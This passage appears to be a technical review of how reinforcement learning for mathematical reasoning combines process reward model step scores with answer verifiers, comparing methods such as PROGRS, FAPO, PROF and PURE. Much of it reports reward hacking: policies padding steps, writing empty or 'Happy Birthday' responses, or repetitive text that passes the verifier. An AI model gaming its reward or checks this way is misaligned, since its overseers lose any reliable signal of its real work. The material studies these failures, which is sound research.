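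With λ at 1, the train example gives A +1.9, B +1.3, C −0.7 and D −1.3. C gets a smaller penalty than D because it calculates the speed correctly, but it can't score higher than a right answer. B scores higher than it would under outcome rewards alone, because right responses keep their whole process score. If every answer in a group is right, PROGRS reinforces all of them, including the flawed ones. PAPO, by contrast, applies process scores only to right responses.

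The subtraction changes the average update because it applies only to wrong responses. A constant bonus for wrong answers makes them more likely, and removing that bonus is the method's main benefit. The researchers argue that the subtraction makes updates less noisy without changing them on average, but that would be true only if they subtracted the same constant for every response.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight responses per problem. PROGRS averaged 35.6% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for outcome-only training. Without the subtraction, the average fell to 32.2%. PROGRS also lowers the process scores of responses whose step scores fluctuate sharply, and without that adjustment the average was 32.5%. The two parts therefore contributed about equally across the six benchmarks, but the subtraction mattered more on MATH-500, where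 accuracy fell from 74.9% to 67.8% without it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS beat the better of two outcome-only runs on three benchmarks and trailed it on the other three.

TP-GRPO treats parts of a response unequally. He, Mu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* for models that try several approaches before writing up an answer. A judge model labels the steps, and consecutive steps with the same label form one "thought".

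- In a response with a right answer, the judge looks for places where the response itself acknowledges a mistake, then traces the mistake to its source. Sound thoughts keep the ordinary outcome advantage, and mistaken ones get that advantage minus αq, where q is the share of the group's answers that are right and α is a constant.
- In a response with a wrong answer, the judge checks which thoughts appear in the final write-up. Those keep the negative outcome advantage, and the rest get zero, because an abandoned approach may have been a good one.

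Suppose A had first calculated 150 × 4 = 600, then corrected the mistake by starting again. With α at 1 and half the group right, the false start would get +0.5 and the rest of the response +1. The deduction is small on problems that the policy seldom solves, so the policy can explore freely there. Because steps are merged into thoughts, repeating a well-scored step also earns nothing extra.

The four original responses contain no false starts, so TP-GRPO treats them exactly as outcome-only GRPO does. B keeps its +1 because it contains no acknowledgement of its errors. The method is better at discouraging wasted effort than at detecting right answers reached by unsound reasoning. Because its aim is modest, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem, and replacing a 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average result by only 0.3 points.

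TP-GRPO improved small models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.1% to 50.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 63.8% to 67.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Outcome-only GRPO reached 49.6% and 65.3%. The smaller model needed 140 updates with TP-GRPO, compared with 850 for outcome-only training.

That comparison exaggerates the saving because He and colleagues dropped responses that received no process reward, and the count of updates excludes the work of sampling those responses and running the judge. They also chose the smaller model's final checkpoint after seeing its AIME results. Using process rewards only on correct responses, or only on incorrect ones, gave mixed results. With correct responses alone, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2025, below its starting score of 22.5%.

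### When to stop rewarding lucky answers

Fallbacks, PROGRS and TP-GRPO all leave B with a large positive advantage. A strict gate would prevent this, but it could remove the only useful signal on a hard problem. If eight attempts produce one flawed response with the right answer and seven wrong answers, a strict gate gives all eight the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. An outcome reward gives the response with the right answer an advantage of +2.65. A product gate gives it the same advantage for any nonzero process score, because GRPO rescales the rewards within the group.

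Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FAPO* that right answers with flawed reasoning help a model learn at first but hinder it later. In three models, 20% to 40% of right answers on DAPO-MATH had flawed reasoning. The flaws were most common on problems that a model seldom solved. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. But Wen and colleagues had seen valid reasoning become more common during outcome training of a 32-billion-parameter model, so the trend may depend on the model or the judge.

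In a preliminary run, Ding and colleagues gave correct answers reached through flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers, which amounts to a strict gate. The model improved more slowly at first than with outcome rewards, but ended up clearly more accurate on AIME 2024.

FAPO tries to keep both the early speed and the later benefit. A sound response with a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed-correct response earns 1 − λ. If a is the share of sound right responses in the group and w is the share of wrong ones, a flawed-correct response has a positive advantage as long as

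$$\frac{a}{w} < \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1$$

The researchers set λ to 1, so a flawed-correct response earns 0. Training then reinforces such a response while wrong responses outnumber sound ones, and discourages it once sound responses outnumber wrong ones. The number of flawed-correct responses doesn't affect this. The switch happens separately for each problem, so at any stage of training the policy can still benefit from lucky answers on problems it finds hard.

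In the train example, one response is sound and two are wrong, so B gets +0.30, A gets +1.51, and C and D get −0.90 each. If D had been right and sound, B would have got −0.30.

FAPO needs a judge model that can recognise flaws in responses with correct answers. Ding and colleagues found that small models were too critical, flagging faults as minor as an unsimplified fraction, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 85,000 responses labelled by a larger model. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. When the judge correctly reported a flaw, they subtracted up to 1 from the reward, depending on how far the reported location was from the labelled first error. This penalty discourages the judge from guessing that a response is flawed without locating the error.

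With this judge, FAPO was more accurate than outcome-only training at nearly every checkpoint on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning also fell, and responses didn't get longer. Among these designs, this is the most direct evidence that a process signal can improve both accuracy and the reasoning behind right answers. It is less clear that delaying the penalty caused these gains, because the strict preliminary run used a different judge.

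### Few direct comparisons

Most of these studies compare a design with outcome-only training or with reduced versions of itself. PROGRS is a partial exception because its developers tested several other uses of the same PRM, with four responses per problem.

| Use of the process score | Average accuracy on six benchmarks, % |
|---|---|
| PROGRS: subtract the average of the wrong responses, from wrong responses only | 34.4 |
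| Subtract the average of the whole group from every response | 29.2 |
| Reward each step | 27.8 |
| Drop responses with erratic step scores before training | 27.1 |
| Reward each response's rank within the group | 24.0 |

The researchers state that PROGRS came first on all six benchmarks, but in their results, subtracting the whole group's average did better on AIME 2024 and slightly better on AMC 2023. The overall gap is still large and supports treating right and wrong responses differently. The comparison doesn't include a correctness gate, a fallback or a delayed penalty.

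Results from separate papers can't fill this gap, because even their baselines differ. After outcome-only GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 61.7% on MATH-500 in the VeriGate study and 77.8% in the H²R study. This 16-point difference is several times the average gain of either VeriGate or PROGRS over outcome rewards.

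## Selecting training samples on which the two signals agree

A correctness gate stops step scores from outweighing a wrong answer, but the scores still form part of the reward for correct answers. Ye and colleagues leave them out of the reward. They argue that a PRM makes too many mistakes for a policy to optimise it directly, especially once training has changed the kind of text the policy produces. It may still be accurate enough to select the responses used for training. Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), first published in September 2025, keeps the responses on which the PRM and the verifier agree and trains on them using only the verifier's reward.

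### How the filter chooses

PROF adds a selection stage to GRPO:

1. The policy writes more responses to each problem than training will use. In the main experiments it writes eight, and four go into the update.
2. The verifier splits the responses into right and wrong answers.
3. The PRM scores every step, and the trainer ranks the responses within each group by their average step score, with an adjustment for the number of steps.
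4. The trainer keeps the right answers with the highest averages and the wrong answers with the lowest, in numbers as nearly equal as possible.
5. GRPO calculates advantages for the remaining responses from their outcome rewards.

The printed formula for the fourth stage seems to favor wrong answers with strong steps, but Ye and colleagues describe keeping those with weak steps in both the abstract and the discussion of the ablations. Their description makes more sense, because training on a wrong answer with mostly good steps would discourage those steps.

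*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a different filter, ProFIL, which uses a probe instead of scoring steps. The probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to estimate how far a response's reasoning is performative, or written for show. A response with a right answer gets no reward and an advantage of zero if its average estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.2 for programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 0.5 for other tasks.

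The table shows what these filters would do with the four answers to the train problem if PROF kept two of them and the probe flagged only B.

| Filter | A: right and sound | B: right but flawed | C: wrong but fluent | D: wrong and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome-only GRPO) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| PROF on right and wrong answers | +1 | Dropped | Dropped | −1 |
| PROF on right answers only | +1 | Dropped | −1 or dropped, at random | −1 or dropped, at random |
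| Probe filter | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

All three filters stop reinforcing B without discouraging it, whereas a strict gate would give it an advantage of −0.58. Not discouraging B is useful when the scorer may be wrong about it. The probe might not flag B at all, since it detects reasoning that is for show and B's fault is two arithmetic errors. ProFIL's formula also sets the advantage to zero for any wrong answer that the probe flags, which removes the penalty for that answer.

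Training can still push a score up when the score isn't part of the reward. Under PROF, a right answer is more likely to enter the update if the PRM scores its steps highly, so training still favours such steps. A wrong answer can also be left out of the update, and so avoid its penalty, if its steps score highly, as happens with C. But this pressure is more limited than under a weighted sum, because no step score can give a wrong answer a positive advantage, and once a response ranks high enough to be kept, a higher score has no further benefit.

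### Accuracy with and without the filter

Ye and colleagues trained three policies and measured their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses to each problem. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored the steps throughout.

| Policy | Outcome-only GRPO, % | Weighted sum, % | Better PROF variant, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
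| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

The gains over outcome-only training are 3.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points. These are slightly inflated because the last column reports whichever variant scored better. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse with PROF than with plain GRPO on AIME 2024, though that benchmark has only 30 problems.

The choice of variant mattered most for LLaMA. Filtering only the right answers gave 25.4%, filtering both groups 23.9%, and filtering only the wrong answers 22.7%, which is below plain GRPO. Ye and colleagues note that the PRM was trained on the Qwen family's solutions, so it probably scores LLaMA's less accurately. They recommend filtering only right answers when the PRM is unreliable, and filtering both groups when it is reliable and speed matters. They conclude that PROF depends less on a strong PRM than competing methods do. The LLaMA results support this, since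 with the same PRM the weighted sum scored 7.9 points below outcome-only training.

### How the weighted sum failed

For the weighted sum, Ye and colleagues averaged the PRM's scores over the steps of each response, multiplied the average by 0.8 and added it to the outcome reward. If a right answer earns a full point, this matches a process weight λ of about 0.44 in the earlier formula. In that case, every right answer would have outscored every wrong one in its group, yet training still went badly.

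The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell quickly towards zero while its responses kept getting longer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to raise its average score with wordy and repetitive steps. Averaging removes the reward for having more steps, but a policy can still dilute a bad step with safe ones. In the earlier ten-step trace with one bad step, adding ten steps scored 0.95 would raise the average from 0.88 to 0.91 without fixing anything. This tactic works even when λ is low, because λ cancels out in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

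*PRPO* (2026) provides separate support. Its baseline using average PRM scores usually did worse than GRPO on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where the problems are hard and the scores are noisy. But when combined with the paper's method of aligning the two signals, the same averages raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH by about two points, to 66.0%.

### Whether the gain comes from the PRM or from extra sampling

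PROF samples eight responses per problem and the GRPO baseline samples four, which gives PROF an advantage unrelated to step scores. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, a group of four gives no outcome signal 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a group of eight. Keeping four of the eight, with a balance of correct and incorrect responses, would therefore help even if the trainer chose them without using step scores.

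Ye and colleagues compared the PRM filter with a random filter, which also sampled extra responses and kept a balanced set but did not use the PRM. The random filter did only slightly better than GRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from using the PRM to select responses.

The extra sampling still takes compute. The researchers count one unit for generating a response and three for training on it, then add the compute for running the PRM. GRPO generates four responses per problem and trains on all of them, which takes 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 units. PROF generates eight and trains on four, which takes 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 units before counting the PRM, as much as GRPO with five responses per problem. The researchers compared the methods at matched compute on problems of different difficulty, and their overall conclusion is that PROF consistently improves accuracy over strong baselines.

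A filter limited to a fixed sampling budget may do much worse. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared several uses of one PRM, and dropping responses with erratic step scores scored far below the centred bonus. This isn't a direct test of PROF, because the filter didn't select on disagreement between the PRM and the verifier. But every method in the comparison started with four responses per problem, so dropping any left fewer to learn from.

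### Which parts of the filter matter

Filtering right answers matters more than filtering wrong ones. On both Qwen models, a version that used the PRM to choose among right answers but picked wrong answers at random ended up about as accurate as the full method, though it learned more slowly. Using the PRM to choose only among wrong answers worked slightly less well. Ye and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning behind right answers matters more to training than agreement between the signals on wrong ones. This fits PAPO's results, where limiting process scores to right answers also helped.

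The worst variant ranked all the responses together instead of separating the right ones from the wrong ones. Wrong answers often contain several correct steps, so the PRM gives them fairly high scores. They then appear to conflict with the verifier, and the trainer discards too many of them. Subtracting the batch average from the step scores didn't correct this. The share of right answers among the retained responses still differed by more than two percentage points from the share before filtering.

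With the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers also varied how they chose the responses.

| Selection rule | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Average step score, balanced groups (PROF) | 51.7 |
| Lowest step score, balanced groups | 50.9 |
| Sum of step scores, balanced groups | 50.6 |
| Average step score, original mix of right and wrong answers | 50.6 |
| Number of steps, with no PRM scores | 47.6 |

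The last row tests whether PROF works simply by favouring longer solutions. It doesn't seem to, because selecting by the number of steps did worse than plain GRPO. During that run the number of steps rose sharply and then suddenly dropped. Averaging the step scores may have worked better than taking the lowest one because a single PRM error affects the average less.

Sampling more responses while still training on four makes the filter stricter. As the number of samples increased from 4 to 16, accuracy rose and then fell, a decline Ye and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. When they applied the filter only to responses with correct answers, the decline began later, after 12 samples. A PRM's errors can therefore harm training when selection is strict enough, even though its scores are not part of the reward.

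### Whether the reasoning got better

Before training, a judge model found flaws in 26.3% of the base model's right answers. Dropping the half of the right answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would remove 50%.

That is useful but far from precise. Of 1,000 solutions with right answers, 263 would be flawed and 737 sound. The filter would discard 500 of them, about 173 flawed and 327 sound. This would reduce the flawed share from 26.3% to about 18%, but it would also remove 44% of the sound solutions.

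After training, the judge found flaws in 8% of right answers from the model trained with GRPO and 6% from the model trained with PROF. On these figures, outcome rewards alone accounted for most of the improvement, and PROF's filter lowered the flawed share by a further two percentage points. This counts against the argument that outcome rewards entrench bad reasoning, and it agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that valid reasoning becomes more common during outcome training. It conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that the flawed share stayed near 30%. They used a different judge and tracked the policy on DAPO-Math problems, many of which are hard for a 7-billion-parameter model.

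However, the fall from 26.3% to 8% doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Each figure covers only correct answers, and a trained model correctly answers problems that the base model failed. The judge therefore assessed different sets of solutions, and the share with flaws depends heavily on how hard the problems are.

The judge's instructions also count skipped steps and unsupported jumps as flaws, alongside arithmetic errors, logical errors and misused theorems. A model that learns to write out more of its working would therefore improve on this measure even if its underlying reasoning stayed the same. The comparison between 8% and 6% is not affected by the change in ability from base to trained model, but the judge would have to assess about 1,300 right answers from each model to distinguish a two-point gap clearly from chance.

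Other evidence suggests that PROF makes solutions more complete. Ye and colleagues took problems that both the PROF and GRPO models had solved and used a model to finish each solution eight times from every step. Completions from PROF's steps succeeded more often, by 9.2% on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 and by as much as 37.4% on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics questions. PROF's solutions also had more steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged their reasoning more complete and detailed. In one example, the PROF model lists a number's divisors and adds them up, while the GRPO model skips all the important working.

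These results are stronger evidence about completeness than about validity, because completions can reach the correct answer even when a step is wrong. PROF's solutions also got higher PRM scores, but from the same PRM that had selected the training data, so the scores would have risen even if the policy had only learned to produce what that PRM scores highly.

### Filtering a teacher's feedback

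A filter can also discard parts of a response, as *Beyond Imitation* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) does in on-policy distillation. In this kind of training, a student model writes a response and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every token. Distillation gives detailed feedback without a PRM, but it measures similarity to the teacher, so it can penalize a useful step that the teacher would have written differently.

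One of their examples is a problem about a triangle with two sides of 5 and a base of 8. Its height is the square root of a whole number x, and the question asks for the product of the largest and smallest possible x. The height is 3, so x can only be 9 and the answer is 81. In one passage the student reaches 81. A later passage suggests that the sides might be 5, 8 and 8 instead. This confused passage is closer to what the teacher would have written, so the student gets a smaller penalty for it than for the correct one.

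Yang and colleagues look for such conflicts as follows:

1. They divide the response at expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "alternatively", with at least three sentences between divisions.
2. At each division, the student has to answer at once, eight times. The share of right answers estimates its chance of success from there, and a passage's progress is the change in that chance.
3. They merge neighbouring passages that move the chance in the same direction. The progress of a merged passage depends only on the estimates at its two ends, so errors in between cancel out.
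4. They rank the passages by progress and compare neighbours in the ranking. For passages a and b, with progress P and average distance from the teacher κ, the conflict is

$$v(a,b) = \max\bigl(0,\ (P_a - P_b)(\kappa_a - \kappa_b)\bigr)$$

5. They leave the most conflicting passages, up to about 30% of the total, out of the update.

In the triangle example, the useful passage has a progress of +0.125 and a distance of 0.114, while the confused one has a progress of −0.125 and a distance of 0.049. Their conflict is the difference in progress times the difference in distance, 0.25 × 0.065, or about 0.016. Both passages receive this score, so it shows that the teacher's feedback ranks them in the wrong order but not which of the two penalties is misleading.

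PROF uses a noisy step scorer to select responses for a reliable verifier. Here, known answers help determine which parts of a teacher's less reliable feedback to trust, which nearly reverses the roles. The progress score can credit a wrong step, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's step advantages can. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy but not flaws in the reasoning, so their results don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

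The filter improved accuracy modestly. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 29.7% across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench before training, 32.6% after ordinary distillation and 35.1% with the filter. All of the improvement over ordinary distillation came from the two AIME sets, where it amounted to nine more correct answers out of 240. With a second student and teacher, the filter raised the average by only 0.4 points.

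The ablations are more informative because the differences are larger. Without merging, accuracy fell from 32.5% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 25.8% to 11.7% on AIME 2025, both below the untrained student's results. Leaving out up to 50% of the passages instead of 30% lowered accuracy nearly as much. A filter that uses noisy scores or removes too much can therefore be worse than no filter, even though it never adds a reward of its own.

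### What filters throw away

PROF discards at least half of the responses its policy writes without training on them. The researchers count training on a response as three times as much computation as writing it, so PROF skips the larger part for each response it discards. Estimating progress takes much more computation. A response with ten divisions needs 80 forced answers of up to 300 tokens each, so filtering it can take up to 24,000 tokens, while the response itself can be at most 7,168 tokens long. Yang and colleagues list reducing this computation as future work.

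The more worrying loss is sound but unusual reasoning that the PRM scores too low. If a PRM was trained mostly on solutions to the train problem that calculate the speed, it may give a lower score to the valid one that multiplies 150 by 1.6. PROF would then drop that solution whenever enough conventional ones were available. Ding and colleagues found that even a 72-billion-parameter PRM from the same family as PROF's caught most correct answers with flawed reasoning only by also flagging many with sound reasoning.

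Dropping an unusual solution does less harm than penalising it, but over many updates the policy may still settle on the approaches the PRM prefers. One hint of this is that entropy fell slightly faster under PROF than under plain GRPO, though still gradually. Average accuracy wouldn't reveal this narrowing. A better test would be to count how many problems the policy can solve when given many attempts at each.

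PROF also does least on hard problems, where flawed reasoning is most common. The trainer keeps two right and two wrong answers out of eight, so it must accept every right answer when there are only one or two. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, 96% of groups have two right answers or fewer, so the PRM can almost never remove a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. If such a response is the only right answer, it enters the update with three wrong ones and gets an advantage of +1.73. On easy problems, the filter has plenty of right answers to choose from, but if all eight are right, the four it keeps have equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from them.

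## Whether step scores survive being optimised

Supporters of outcome rewards expect a policy to exploit any learned scorer that judges its steps. They can point to DeepSeek's abandoned PRMs and to the weighted sum that failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Supporters of step rewards reply that these failures came from the particular scorers and how their scores were used. The disagreement is limited to training, since even DeepSeek found PRMs good at choosing among finished solutions.

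### Why a good ranker can be a bad reward

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs from the same base model on the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other without labels. When each PRM chose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 60.0% with the labelled PRM and 60.1% with the unlabelled one. But when the researchers used the PRMs as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy, training with the labelled PRM collapsed within 50 updates, while training with the unlabelled one ran to the end without trouble.

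A selection test can't reveal this difference because it uses full attempts at the problem, much like the solutions in the PRM's training data. During training, a policy can start producing very different text, such as an empty response or the same sentence fifty times. A PRM that has learned only from full attempts may give such text almost any score, and training will push the policy towards whatever text scores highly.

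A scorer may also rank ordinary responses correctly by relying on features that stop indicating quality once a policy learns to produce them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly preferred the response that kept to the limit, but one of its reasons was that the response announced "Under 100 Characters", and it hadn't checked the length. A policy trained on that judge could earn reward by putting the same words above an advertisement of any length.

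### Training on PRM scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. They ran the training with two public PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

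With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The policies exploited the two PRMs in opposite ways. The policy trained with Skywork's PRM produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while the one trained with Qwen's answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that only detects errors doesn't penalise it.

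To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had a model rephrase the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Before rephrasing, the untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's score fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much real improvement because accuracy stayed close to zero.

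In an earlier test with a larger version of the Skywork PRM, rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed their scores. A PRM can therefore seem insensitive to style until a policy optimised against it learns a style that it scores highly.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, but their training runs are too narrow to establish this in general. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it produced little correct work for even a perfect PRM to reinforce. The reward also lacked the final-answer check that most hybrids include. The runs are still relevant to hybrids, which often have to rely on process scores when every answer in a group is wrong, because they consisted almost entirely of such groups. VeriGate, which uses centred PRM scores only in those groups, improved accuracy, though its policies also trained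 on many groups with a right answer.

### Adding up later scores or taking the worst

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the exploitation on the way trainers turn step scores into credit. The standard method in reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score of n steps, the credit for step t is

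$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The penalty for the worst step also applies to the steps before it, because they led to it. Later steps are neither rewarded nor penalised, because they can no longer change the solution's value.

Suppose a PRM scores good steps positively and bad steps negatively, and a policy writes a four-step solution with an error in the third step. The table shows the credit for each step before the trainer compares the solution with other responses. In the padded version, the policy adds two more harmless remarks, each scored 0.7.

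| Step | PRM score | Credit by summing | Credit by summing, padded version | Worst-step credit, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| 2. Announces a plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes a wrong calculation | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 4. Adds a harmless remark | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |

Summing gives even the wrong calculation positive credit, and padding raises that credit from 0.1 to 1.5. Worst-step credit doesn't change when the policy adds remarks. In practice, PURE approximates it by multiplying each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

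$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With T set to 0.1, nearly all the weight in this example falls on the −0.6. The trainer can then add up the new scores as usual.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train a Qwen2.5-Math policy on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they assigned credit by summing the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the policy scored about 30% across five benchmarks, down from 39.5% at the start. The policy had learned to write plans without solving the problems. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

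With worst-step credit, the researchers could compare three rewards. The mixed reward used the PRM on every problem and the verifier on a tenth of them.

| Policy | Before training, % | PRM only, % | Verifier only, % | PRM + some verifier, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

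The PRM alone did about as well as the verifier alone, and the runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The mixture did best with all three policies. Its largest lead over the verifier, five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from nine more correct answers on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions. Its lead on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because accuracy rose on four of the five benchmarks.

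These figures are for the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. Every policy trained on the PRM alone ended up exploiting it, in one case at step 270. The policies wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for an opening remark can't take into account whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this unavoidable with current PRM designs. The mixed run stayed stable, which they attribute to the verified answers.

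Policies also exploited how the trainer compared responses. When it subtracted an average process reward at each step, responses with more steps lost more reward, so policies learned to put a huge amount of text into one step. Subtracting the average at each token instead removed that incentive.

### Milder exploitation without human labels

Gadetsky and colleagues reused PURE's code and worst-step credit to compare their two PRMs. To train the PRM without labels, they insert a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after a possible first error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. They do this for about 13 solutions at once, so that the model can use the other solutions as context for each one. The PRM then learns to choose the error positions that make the signs most probable.

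With the labelled PRM, all three policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which still scored about 0.65. With the unlabelled PRM, the two Qwen2.5-Math policies were trained three times each and finished all 532 updates without any sign of exploitation. The smaller policy averaged about four points higher than it did with verifier-only training.

The third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited the unlabelled PRM, but later and less severely. After about 100 updates, it began writing one correct step and then stopping. When asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 could be 3 or −3. This response was relevant to the problem but did not solve it, yet it scored 0.99.

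The researchers then trained a new PRM on the unlabelled PRM's step judgements, using them as ordinary labels. Exploitation through empty responses disappeared again, but the policy now put its whole solution into one long step. The protection therefore seems to come from the labels and not from the unusual training method. It is still unclear why these labels protect better than human ones.

Better error detection doesn't explain the difference. The unlabelled PRM has an average F1 score of about 48 on ProcessBench, while PURE's PRM scored 57.5 and PURE's policies still exploited it.

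The study also casts doubt on PURE's main remedy. Adding the verifier on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably delay exploitation, and in one run with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math policy and the labelled PRM, exploitation began earlier. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that more verified problems or different weights might help. A small amount of verification may therefore be enough for some PRMs but not others.

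### Rewards tied to the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the scorer estimates. Their conditional reward model predicts h(t), the probability that step t ruins the solution, given that no earlier step has. The estimated chance of reaching the right answer after T steps is the probability that none of them has ruined it, and each step's reward is its contribution to the logarithm of that chance:

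$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr), \qquad r_t = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

If two steps each have a 5% chance of ruining a solution and a third has a 50% chance, the estimated chance of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 45%. The rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −0.69. No step's reward can exceed zero, so adding steps can't raise the total. Another step with a 5% risk would lower the estimate to 43%.

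Zhang and colleagues used these conditional rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training remained stable without any verifier. When they instead used an ordinary PRM or another step scorer, both trained on the same data, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the policy averaged about 48.5% with conditional rewards alone, 43.7% with verifier rewards alone and 49.7% with both.

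The result is promising, but it comes from a single policy. Nearly half of the lead over verifier rewards comes from four more right answers on AIME 2024's 30 questions. Zhang and colleagues also argue from reward shaping that their step rewards leave the best policy unchanged. As with PRIME, the guarantee doesn't quite apply, because the rewards add up to the scorer's estimate of success rather than actual success. In principle, a policy could still gain by producing a short, empty response that the scorer rates as safe.

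### What tests without training can find

Testing a PRM on edited solutions takes much less computation than training a policy. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) took correct solutions, made their answers wrong, and searched for further edits that would make a PRM score the edited solution higher than the original.

Most of the successful edits to GSM8K solutions added fluent checking steps after the wrong answer. If the original solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and the padding has m steps with an average score of ū, the overall average changes by

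$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

When step scores are averaged, padding that scores above the original average dilutes low scores, as it could in Ye and colleagues' weighted sum, but it can't raise the lowest score. On GSM8K, the search found 44 successful edits using the average of the Qwen PRM's step scores, but only one using the lowest score. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it found 41 using the average and 19 using the lowest score, although the largest gain was only 0.02 with the lowest score, compared with 0.23 with the average.

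Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the PRM on successful edits and attacked it again. Before this repair, they could raise the score of a wrong version for 8 of 54 new problems, and afterwards for only 2 to 4. The worst remaining attack still had more than half its original effect. Training on their carefully varied collection of attacks worked no better than training on randomly chosen ones. They didn't train a policy on the repaired PRM, so it is unknown whether the repair would last.

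Static tests can also mislead in the other direction, by making a PRM look more robust than it is. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well on the smaller Skywork PRM and hardly at all on the larger one. It failed completely on the Qwen PRM, yet a policy trained against that PRM gave the same empty sentence every time. The search only added text to existing solutions, while the policy was free to leave the solution out.

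### Policies exploit outcome rewards too

Fluent wording doesn't affect a verifier's result, but a policy can still learn to pass the check without doing the task. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they doubled the weight of the process rewards in a mixed run. At training step 361, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive responses that the verifier accepted as correct, and training collapsed four steps later. Using a repetition detector to deny such responses any reward didn't help much, because the policy found kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

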